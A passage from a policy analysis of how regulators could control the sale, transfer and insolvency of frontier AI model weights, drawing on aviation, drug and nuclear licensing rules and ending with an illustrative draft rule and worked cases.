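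### Which conditions could the authority check after a sale?

Suppose Company C has bought Model M and accepted Lab A's five conditions. With today's methods, the authority could check the copy it knows about fairly well:

| Condition | What the authority could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the weights | Company C's site, staff and access records | A weakness that appears between visits |
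| Store them only in an inspected data centre | That the listed copy is there | A second copy somewhere else |
| Do not publish them | Whether a model that appears online comes from Model M | Which company leaked it |
| Report incidents | Company C's reports against its logs and staff interviews | A theft that nobody noticed |
| Withdraw Model M on order | That the public service and the listed chips have stopped | Private use on other chips |

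The authority would have to make the same checks at Lab A if it had kept a copy.

New technology could help most with the order to withdraw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses chips that would regularly report their work and lose some functions if the inspector did not confirm receipt. The authority could then repeat a sample of the reported work and compare the answers. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so a cheat could blame rounding when the answers don't match. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) largely removes that excuse by predicting the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia chip. But these methods depend on the authority knowing where the chips are, and a private copy of Model M needs only a few dozen.

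### Undoing a sale

Regulators sometimes undo a purchase of shares. Meta bought Giphy, a library of short animated images, in 2020. The CMA ordered Meta to sell it, and Shutterstock bought it in 2023 for $53 million, far less than Meta had paid. The reversal was slow and expensive, but it worked because a share is an entry in a register. Once a new owner is registered, the old one loses its votes and cannot keep a working copy of the shares.

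A court could also cancel the sale of Model M and order Company C to delete the weights, but Company C might wipe every disk that the inspectors knew about and still have a copy. If the court made Lab A refund the price, a dishonest Company C would then have the model for nothing. A right of return, as in American nuclear agreements, would not help either, because Company C could return the weights and keep a copy.

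*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a comment on European guidelines for anonymising personal data, treats a release of weights as something nobody can withdraw, even when a developer shares them with just one known partner. It concludes that any assessment of released weights has to rely on evidence from before the release. The paper is about privacy, but its reasoning applies equally to security.

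Barnett allows that authorities might still be able to stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group had received them, though verifying that nobody had made more copies would be extremely difficult. Acting quickly against Company C would therefore be worthwhile even if the authority could never be sure it had succeeded.

A share sale is easier to undo only if the buyer has not copied the model. If Company B bought Lab A and Company B's engineers downloaded Model M the next day, a court could order Company B to return the shares, but the company might still have a copy of the model.

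## What should a transfer rule for frontier models contain?

Nobody can reliably get weights back after a sale, so most of a transfer rule's safeguards have to apply before the weights move. Regulators in other fields use three designs. A consent rule makes a transfer unlawful until the regulator approves it, as with reactors and radio licences. A notice rule requires the parties to tell the regulator and the new owner to accept the existing duties. What might be called a lapse rule ends the licence when the licensed asset changes hands, and the buyer must apply for its own.

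### Notice: selling an approved drug

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not vet a company that buys an approved drug from another. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Change in ownership of an application* (21 CFR 314.72) requires the seller to tell the FDA in writing that it has transferred all its rights. The buyer must send a signed form, the date of the change and a commitment to keep the "agreements, promises, and conditions" that the seller made in its application. It must also confirm that it has a complete copy of the approved application, or ask for the FDA's copy. For generic drugs, GaBI Online's *FDA's new MAPP explains route for changing ownership of generic drug applications* (2020) describes one procedure for a sale to an unrelated company and another for a merger.

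Each new owner makes its promises directly to the FDA, which can enforce them without waiting for the seller to sue. The same happens at every resale, and Lab A could not achieve this by contract.

But the FDA can skip the vetting because it controls the drug in other ways. The new owner can report a new brand name in its annual report, but moving production to another factory normally requires a separate filing and sometimes the FDA's approval. A company that bought only the paperwork couldn't make the drug, whereas Company C could run Model M within hours of receiving the files, without a second check.

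### Aircraft designs: notice in America, consent in Europe

A type certificate is an aviation regulator's approval of an aircraft design. The holder must keep records, investigate defects and work out repairs for as long as aircraft of that type are flying, so it matters who the holder is.

For sales within the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses a notice rule, *Transferability*, 14 CFR 21.47 in the Code of Federal Regulations. Before the sale, the seller must give the FAA the buyer's name and address and the expected date. The holder must also notify the FAA before letting another company use the certificate under a licensing agreement, an arrangement similar to Company D's with Lab A. As with drugs, there is a second check, because the FAA does not allow anyone to transfer a production certificate, the separate permission to build aircraft. A buyer that wants one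 has to apply for it.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires consent for the transfer of a product certificate. *Transfer, surrender, limitation, suspension and revocation of a product related certificate* (2025) instructs EASA staff to check first whether the buyer can do the holder's job, which the buyer usually shows by having EASA's approval as a design organisation. Staff then check that the seller has handed over the design data, test evidence, service history, manuals and any unresolved safety problems. If the buyer falls short, EASA explains why it intends to refuse and gives the buyer time to respond. A final refusal must include reasons and a right of appeal.

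An AI authority could require a similar handover. Along with the weights, Company C would get Lab A's test results, its incident reports, the known ways to bypass Model M's safeguards and the list of existing copies. Without these records, Company C might take months to rediscover problems that Lab A already knew about.

Under the American rule, a type certificate can also move abroad, but only if the United States has an agreement with the other country to accept the product. If the certificate covers a modification to existing aircraft, the agreement must also provide for the transfer of the State of Design's responsibilities, according to the FAA's *Transfer of STC to Companies Outside the U.S*. The State of Design is the country whose regulator is responsible for the design. The FAA advises sellers to ask for guidance well before they finish negotiating.

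When a European aircraft design is transferred to a foreign holder, EASA considers responsibility transferred only once the foreign authority has confirmed that the new holder has all the data and can carry out its duties, and has issued it a certificate. If that certificate covers only some of the aircraft models, the seller and EASA remain responsible for the others.

Both rules would suit a sale of weights between member states. The seller's authority would stay responsible until the buyer's authority confirmed that it had taken over. Lab A would remain licensed and responsible for any copy of Model M it kept, as an aircraft maker remains responsible for the designs it did not sell.

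### Which design suits weights?

| Design | Existing examples | Who examines the buyer first? | What happens to the old conditions? | Main problem for weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Reactors, radio licences, European type certificates | The regulator | They usually pass to the buyer with the licence | Delay |
| Notice | American drug approvals and type certificates | Nobody | The buyer takes them on | An unsuitable buyer gets the files |
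| Lapse | American aircraft production certificates | The regulator, on a new application | They end, and the regulator sets new ones | A period in which nobody is licensed |

A lapse rule looks the strictest because it forces the authority to examine Company C from the beginning. After *Celtic Extraction*, a licence that nobody can transfer should also be harder for an English liquidator to disclaim.

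Ending a licence when the developer is sold can leave the weights unregulated. If Model M's licence lapsed on the day Company B bought Lab A, Lab A would still have the weights but would no longer be bound by any licence conditions. The law could avoid this by making the buyer get its new licence before closing the deal, but the rule would then work much like a consent rule, except that the buyer would have to file a longer application.

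Consent is therefore the best basis for a rule on weights, with two additions. Every new owner should make its commitments directly to the authority, as a drug's new owner does. The authority should also reassess everything that depended on the old holder, such as its staff and data centre, as the FAA does when the buyer of an aircraft design wants to build the aircraft. Notice would be enough for a reorganisation that changed neither who controlled the holder nor who could access the weights.

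### Aircraft whose certificate holder has gone

In aviation, a design whose certificate holder no longer exists is called an orphan. According to EASA's website, a type certificate automatically becomes invalid if its holder ceases to exist, because nobody is left to meet the holder's responsibilities. Aircraft of that type may then no longer operate, apart from some older orphans with a special approval. The staff instruction is slightly more lenient, as it allows EASA in exceptional cases to approve conditions for non-commercial flights by simple aircraft.

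EASA promptly suspends the certificate but prefers to transfer it if aircraft are still in use. It revokes the certificate only if nobody applies to take it over within a reasonable time, because it cannot reverse a revocation. When a holder wants to give up a certificate, EASA publishes the plan, normally at least 15 working days before it takes effect, so that another company can offer to take over. If the old holder is bankrupt and only an administrator is left to answer questions, EASA may rely on the new holder to assess whether the surviving records are good enough.

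An AI authority could follow the same order with Model M by suspending its use, then looking for a buyer, and deleting the weights last. But while grounding an aircraft makes it safer, suspending Model M does not protect the weights, and it stops the income that pays for their security.

The FAA encourages holders to find a new owner for a certificate rather than give it up, according to the trade magazine ISTAT Jetrader (2022). If a certificate seems abandoned, the FAA must first look for the legal holder or the holder's heirs, as its *Request for Information on Current Type Certificate (TC) Holders* explains. If it finds nobody, the FAA's *Processing Surrendered, Abandoned, and Historical Aircraft Type Certificates* (2015) lets it give the engineering data to people who ask for it, which helps owners keep old aircraft safe. An AI authority should not give abandoned weights to people who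 ask for them, though it could still share safety records with anyone who lawfully had a copy.

Company D would need those records. If Lab A disappeared, Company D would still be running Model M, but nobody would be looking for new flaws in it. Under an EASA rule for a similar problem, if an engine's certificate becomes invalid, the aircraft's maker may take over responsibility for the engine, provided it confirms that the aircraft is still airworthy and EASA trusts its technical competence. Company D could likewise keep its copy if it showed that it could look after Model M by itself.

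### What published proposals say about transfer

The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from the AI:FAR research programme at Cambridge, has the clearest rule for moving a model to a new owner. In *AI Regulation*, the blueprint's flow chart, Avin gives the developer exclusive use of a model for some years, an idea borrowed from drug patents. After that period, an audit leads either to open-source release or, if the model looks dangerous, to ownership by a national body or an international consortium.

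The blueprint would provide a new owner for a failed developer's model, but its timing does not suit insolvency, which could happen in the first month of the exclusive period. The chart also has no step for paying the developer, and lenders would want to know about payment before they financed a model. The new owner would be a national body or consortium that could run dangerous models, but Avin marks the creation of such bodies as "Not Started".

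*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a more international plan, in which a group of allied countries led by the United States would train a frontier model together. The partnership could let users everywhere reach the model over the internet, or it could send the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each participating country, which would offer access to local users. An international agency could oversee the transfers and monitor the recipients to stop them from copying the model, passing it on or fine-tuning it to be more dangerous. The plan covers who receives the weights and what they may do afterwards, but not what happens when a recipient is sold or goes bankrupt.

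American bills address the subject indirectly. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress that never became law, counted selling a frontier model outside the developer's custody as deployment. The developer would have had to notify a new federal office, which could have reviewed the model for up to 90 days and prohibited the sale. S. 2938, a 2025 bill in Congress, uses the same definition of deployment. But under the 2024 bill the office would mainly have assessed whether the model had safeguards against helping to make weapons, which a buyer with the weights can remove. It would have learnt little about whether Company C could keep Model M secure.

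The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a pending bill, would require large developers to describe how they protect unpublished weights from unauthorised transfer. It defines a developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model or started to, so these duties would probably not apply to Company C, as in New York. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the bill would also create a public register of large frontier developers and make them disclose their owners. These measures could help an authority notice a change of control, but not a sale of weights to a company that was never on the register.

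*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would create a federal agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. Companies that broke the bill's bans would face a "corporate death penalty". If that means dissolving the company, its permitted models would be left without a responsible owner, and the bill's summary includes no plan for them.

Laboratories could also agree to outside supervision by contract. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) recommends that such contracts specify what happens if a laboratory withdraws or restructures, and that investors, insurers and cloud providers insist on supervision. The paper acknowledges that this would bind only willing laboratories and that lasting oversight needs a statute. A contract could still be useful before a statute passes, particularly if it names a custodian for the weights.

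### Choices about the buyer and the clock

A transfer rule should apply both when someone receives a new copy of the weights and when control of the developer changes, since companies can structure a deal to avoid a rule that covers only one of these.

**Criteria for the buyer.** *Certified Safe* describes access to a model's weights as functionally equivalent to having trained the model, without the cost. On that reasoning, Company C should meet the same standard as Lab A, apart from any rules about the training itself. ControlAI would require applicants for a training licence to submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures, and a buyer could submit the same plans. The authority should also know who is behind the buyer before the buyer sees any confidential files. In Character.AI's case, the public did not know who was behind the lead bidder until a week before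 the auction. If the authority refuses a transfer, it should have to give reasons based on these criteria, because a power to consent can be used to extract unrelated favours.

**Time limit.** The 2024 bill's 90-day limit is a reasonable maximum for a buyer the authority has never inspected. The authority could decide much faster on companies it had already inspected. A company that hoped to buy models could apply to be inspected in advance, and then be reinspected every six months, say, because security can deteriorate.

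A transfer rule should specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. Under American merger law, companies may usually close a deal if the waiting period ends without any action. That protects them from a slow regulator, but it would be a bad rule for weights, because an overworked official could let a dangerous sale through by missing a date. If silence counted as refusal instead, the authority could block a sale without explaining why. As a compromise, the weights could stay where they are after the deadline, and the companies could ask a tribunal for a quick decision. The rule could also make the authority pay for storing the weights until it decides, which would give it a reason to hurry.

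**Penalties.** Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer that fails to file a required document faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Lab A could pay such a fine and still profit from an unlawful sale that brought in an extra $300 million. The penalty for delivering weights without consent should therefore exceed the sale price, and managers should be personally liable, because a bankrupt company may be unable to pay.

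### Choices about the weights and the money

While the authority decides, Model M should stay in Lab A's inspected data centre under the existing conditions. Bidders can test it there or over the internet. Lab A could keep serving customers, which would help pay the guards and preserve the value of the business.

If Lab A's security team leaves, somebody else has to take over within hours. The licence should name an emergency custodian from the start, and Lab A should rehearse the handover while it is still solvent. A national laboratory or a company that runs secure data centres might do the job. A rival developer would have the skills but also a strong interest in studying the model. The custodian would guard the weights without owning them, and the estate should remain responsible for the cost. Otherwise the authority might end up with an unpaid bill, as Ohio did when it took over Kovacs'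 waste site.

A wind-down reserve would pay for this. If guarding Model M costs *m* a month, the authority wants *t* months of cover and supervised deletion costs *d*, the reserve is

*R* = *m* × *t* + *d*

At $3 million a month for 12 months, plus $2 million for deletion, Lab A would have to put $38 million in a trust that its other creditors could not touch. It would have to fund the trust when it got the licence, because a company close to failure has no spare cash. A buyer would have to fund its own reserve before the sale closed.

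This money would cover storage but not compensation for harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimates that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt most AI start-ups and leave victims only partly compensated. The estimate uses outdated company values, including about $60 billion for Anthropic, which has since raised more than that by selling shares. But a liability of that size would probably still bankrupt smaller developers, and a reserve of $38 million would cover only about 0.2% of it.

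### National authority or international body?

A national authority knows the companies, can send inspectors the same day and can get orders from local courts. It may also want to keep a major domestic company in business, or let a friendly buyer have the model at a low price. An international body is less exposed to those pressures, but its members may disagree about a buyer for political reasons. In an American bankruptcy, the exception that lets government agencies enforce safety rules may also not cover an international body.

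An international licensing body for AI could divide the work with national authorities, as EASA does. When a type certificate passes between companies in two EASA member states, EASA remains responsible for the design, so neither government has to hand responsibility to the other. The AI body could similarly keep one register of all licensed models and apply one set of criteria. The national authority in the country receiving the weights would inspect the buyer, and the international body would have a fixed time to object.

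Emergencies need a different rule. If guards are walking out of Lab A's data centre, the local authority should be able to send in the custodian immediately and tell the international body afterwards.

### Four objections

A consent rule would lower sale prices because some of the highest bidders would not qualify, and developers and their lenders would object to this. Part of the reduction is what a buyer would have paid to avoid the conditions, and Lab A never had a right to sell freedom from them. 23andMe still sold for $305 million with its privacy policies attached, though nobody knows what it would have fetched without them. Developers would probably pay somewhat more to borrow, but lenders could take the rule into account before lending if it applied from the day Lab A got its licence.

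Delay is a more serious problem in insolvency. Suppose that Model M is worth $500 million when Lab A fails and that competition from newer models halves its value every year. After *n* days it is worth

$500 million × 0.5^(*n*/365)

| Length of review | Loss of value | Cost of guarding at $3 million a month |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $28 million | $3 million |
| 90 days | $79 million | $9 million |
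| 5½ months, as in the Vistra case | $136 million | $16.5 million |

At this assumed rate, ageing would probably cost the creditors far more than storage. The best response is for the authority to examine bidders while the auction is being prepared. Character.AI held its auction 50 days after filing for bankruptcy, which would have been long enough for a 30-day review of companies the authority already knew. A bidder new to the authority would still delay the sale, and the creditors might reasonably prefer a lower offer from a buyer that could close sooner.

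The rule could also protect incumbents. Companies that already run frontier models are best able to qualify, and they might file objections to stop a newcomer from buying a rival's model cheaply. The 2024 bill stated that new requirements should not keep out new entrants. Published criteria would help, as would a ban, like the FCC's, on comparing the applicant with other possible buyers. A newcomer could also rent space in an approved data centre instead of building one. But good security has high fixed costs, so the rule would still favour large companies somewhat.

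One objection is that this would concentrate power in a few approved buyers. If only four companies qualify and one fails, only the other three can buy its model. Avin lists the concentration of power by developers as a threat, yet moving dangerous models to a national body would concentrate power in a government instead. A consortium in which several member states had to agree on each use would be safer but slower. Competition authorities could still block a purchase that the AI authority had approved, and the AI authority could order the model deleted if buying it would make the only qualified buyer too powerful. None of these measures fully solves the problem, because keeping weights away from careless owners also limits the number of owners.

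### An illustrative draft rule

The following draft is an illustration. No government or organisation has proposed it, and its deadlines and sums are only examples.

1. Nobody may give another company a copy of a licensed model that it can run by itself, or take control of the holder, without the authority's written consent.
2. The buyer must meet the standards for a new holder, name everyone with a significant interest in it and accept the licence conditions directly.
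3. The authority has 30 days to decide on a buyer it has already inspected and 90 days for any other. If it misses the deadline, the weights stay where they are and a tribunal decides within 14 days.
4. The seller remains responsible until the authority confirms the transfer. An independent agent holds the purchase price until the seller has deleted its copies under supervision or received permission to keep them.
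5. If the holder can no longer guard the weights, the authority may move them to the custodian named in the licence.
6. The holder keeps a reserve worth 12 months of guarding plus the cost of deletion.
7. If no qualified buyer appears within 180 days of insolvency, member states may buy the model. Otherwise the authority orders its deletion.
8. No copy may go to a non-member state unless that state has agreed to inspections and to enforce the conditions.

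The national authority would apply the rule. The international body could object to any sale before the deadline, and both would have to consent if the weights crossed a border.

In the first case, Company C, a qualified buyer in a member state, offers $500 million for Model M. The authority inspected Company C four months ago, so the 30-day limit applies. Inspectors check what has changed at its data centre since then. They can reuse Lab A's test results unless Company C plans to fine-tune the model. Company C accepts the five conditions and puts $38 million in its own reserve.

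On day 28 the authority consents. Lab A sends the encrypted files, and inspectors check them against the hash in its inventory. The agent holding the $500 million will not release it until Lab A has deleted its copies under supervision, which gives Lab A a strong reason to delete them quickly. Its managers swear that no copies are left. The authority also approves Company D, which has a copy, as a separate holder, with Company C responsible for warning it about new flaws. Even under this rule, a Lab A engineer might still have a copy at home.

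**Case 2: liquidation with no qualified bidder.** Lab A goes bankrupt and its engineers start to leave. In the second week the authority orders the trustee to hand the weights to the custodian, which draws on the reserve. The only bidders are Lab A's lenders, who offer to cancel part of the $2 billion they are owed. They have no data centre or security staff.

The authority tells them why it intends to refuse and gives them time to respond. They could still qualify by hiring an approved operator to keep the weights and run the model. Suppose they decide that the ageing model isn't worth the expense, and no member state wants to buy it. After 180 days, the authority orders the weights deleted. Guarding them for six months has cost $18 million and deleting them costs $2 million, so the remaining $18 million of the reserve goes back to the creditors.

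The lenders might sue for compensation for their lost collateral. The authority would reply that the licence already included this end-of-life duty when they made the loan. That argument would have a good chance in Canada under *Redwater*, but an American court might not accept it.

**Case 3: a bid from a non-member state.** At another auction of Model M, Company C bids $500 million and Company F, from a state outside the agreement, bids $800 million. Company F has excellent security and would sign all five conditions. The authority must still refuse to let it take the weights, because no government has promised to inspect its data centre or carry out an order to withdraw the model. The FAA would likewise refuse to transfer a type certificate to even a well-qualified buyer in a country without the necessary agreement.

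Company F has two lawful alternatives. It can buy access over the internet from whoever wins, or its government can agree to inspections and enforcement, although 180 days is very little time to negotiate that. The rule doesn't stop Company F from buying Lab A's shares and leaving Model M in the member state, but Company F would need consent, and the authority would have to keep Company F's staff away from the files.

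If the refusal stands, the creditors lose $300 million. That is a large loss for them to bear for the safety of people in every country, and member states might have to share it if they wanted insolvency courts and lenders to support the rule. Lab A's trustee might also be tempted to sell to Company F through an approved company that planned to resell, so the authority would also have to find out who was funding Company C's bid.
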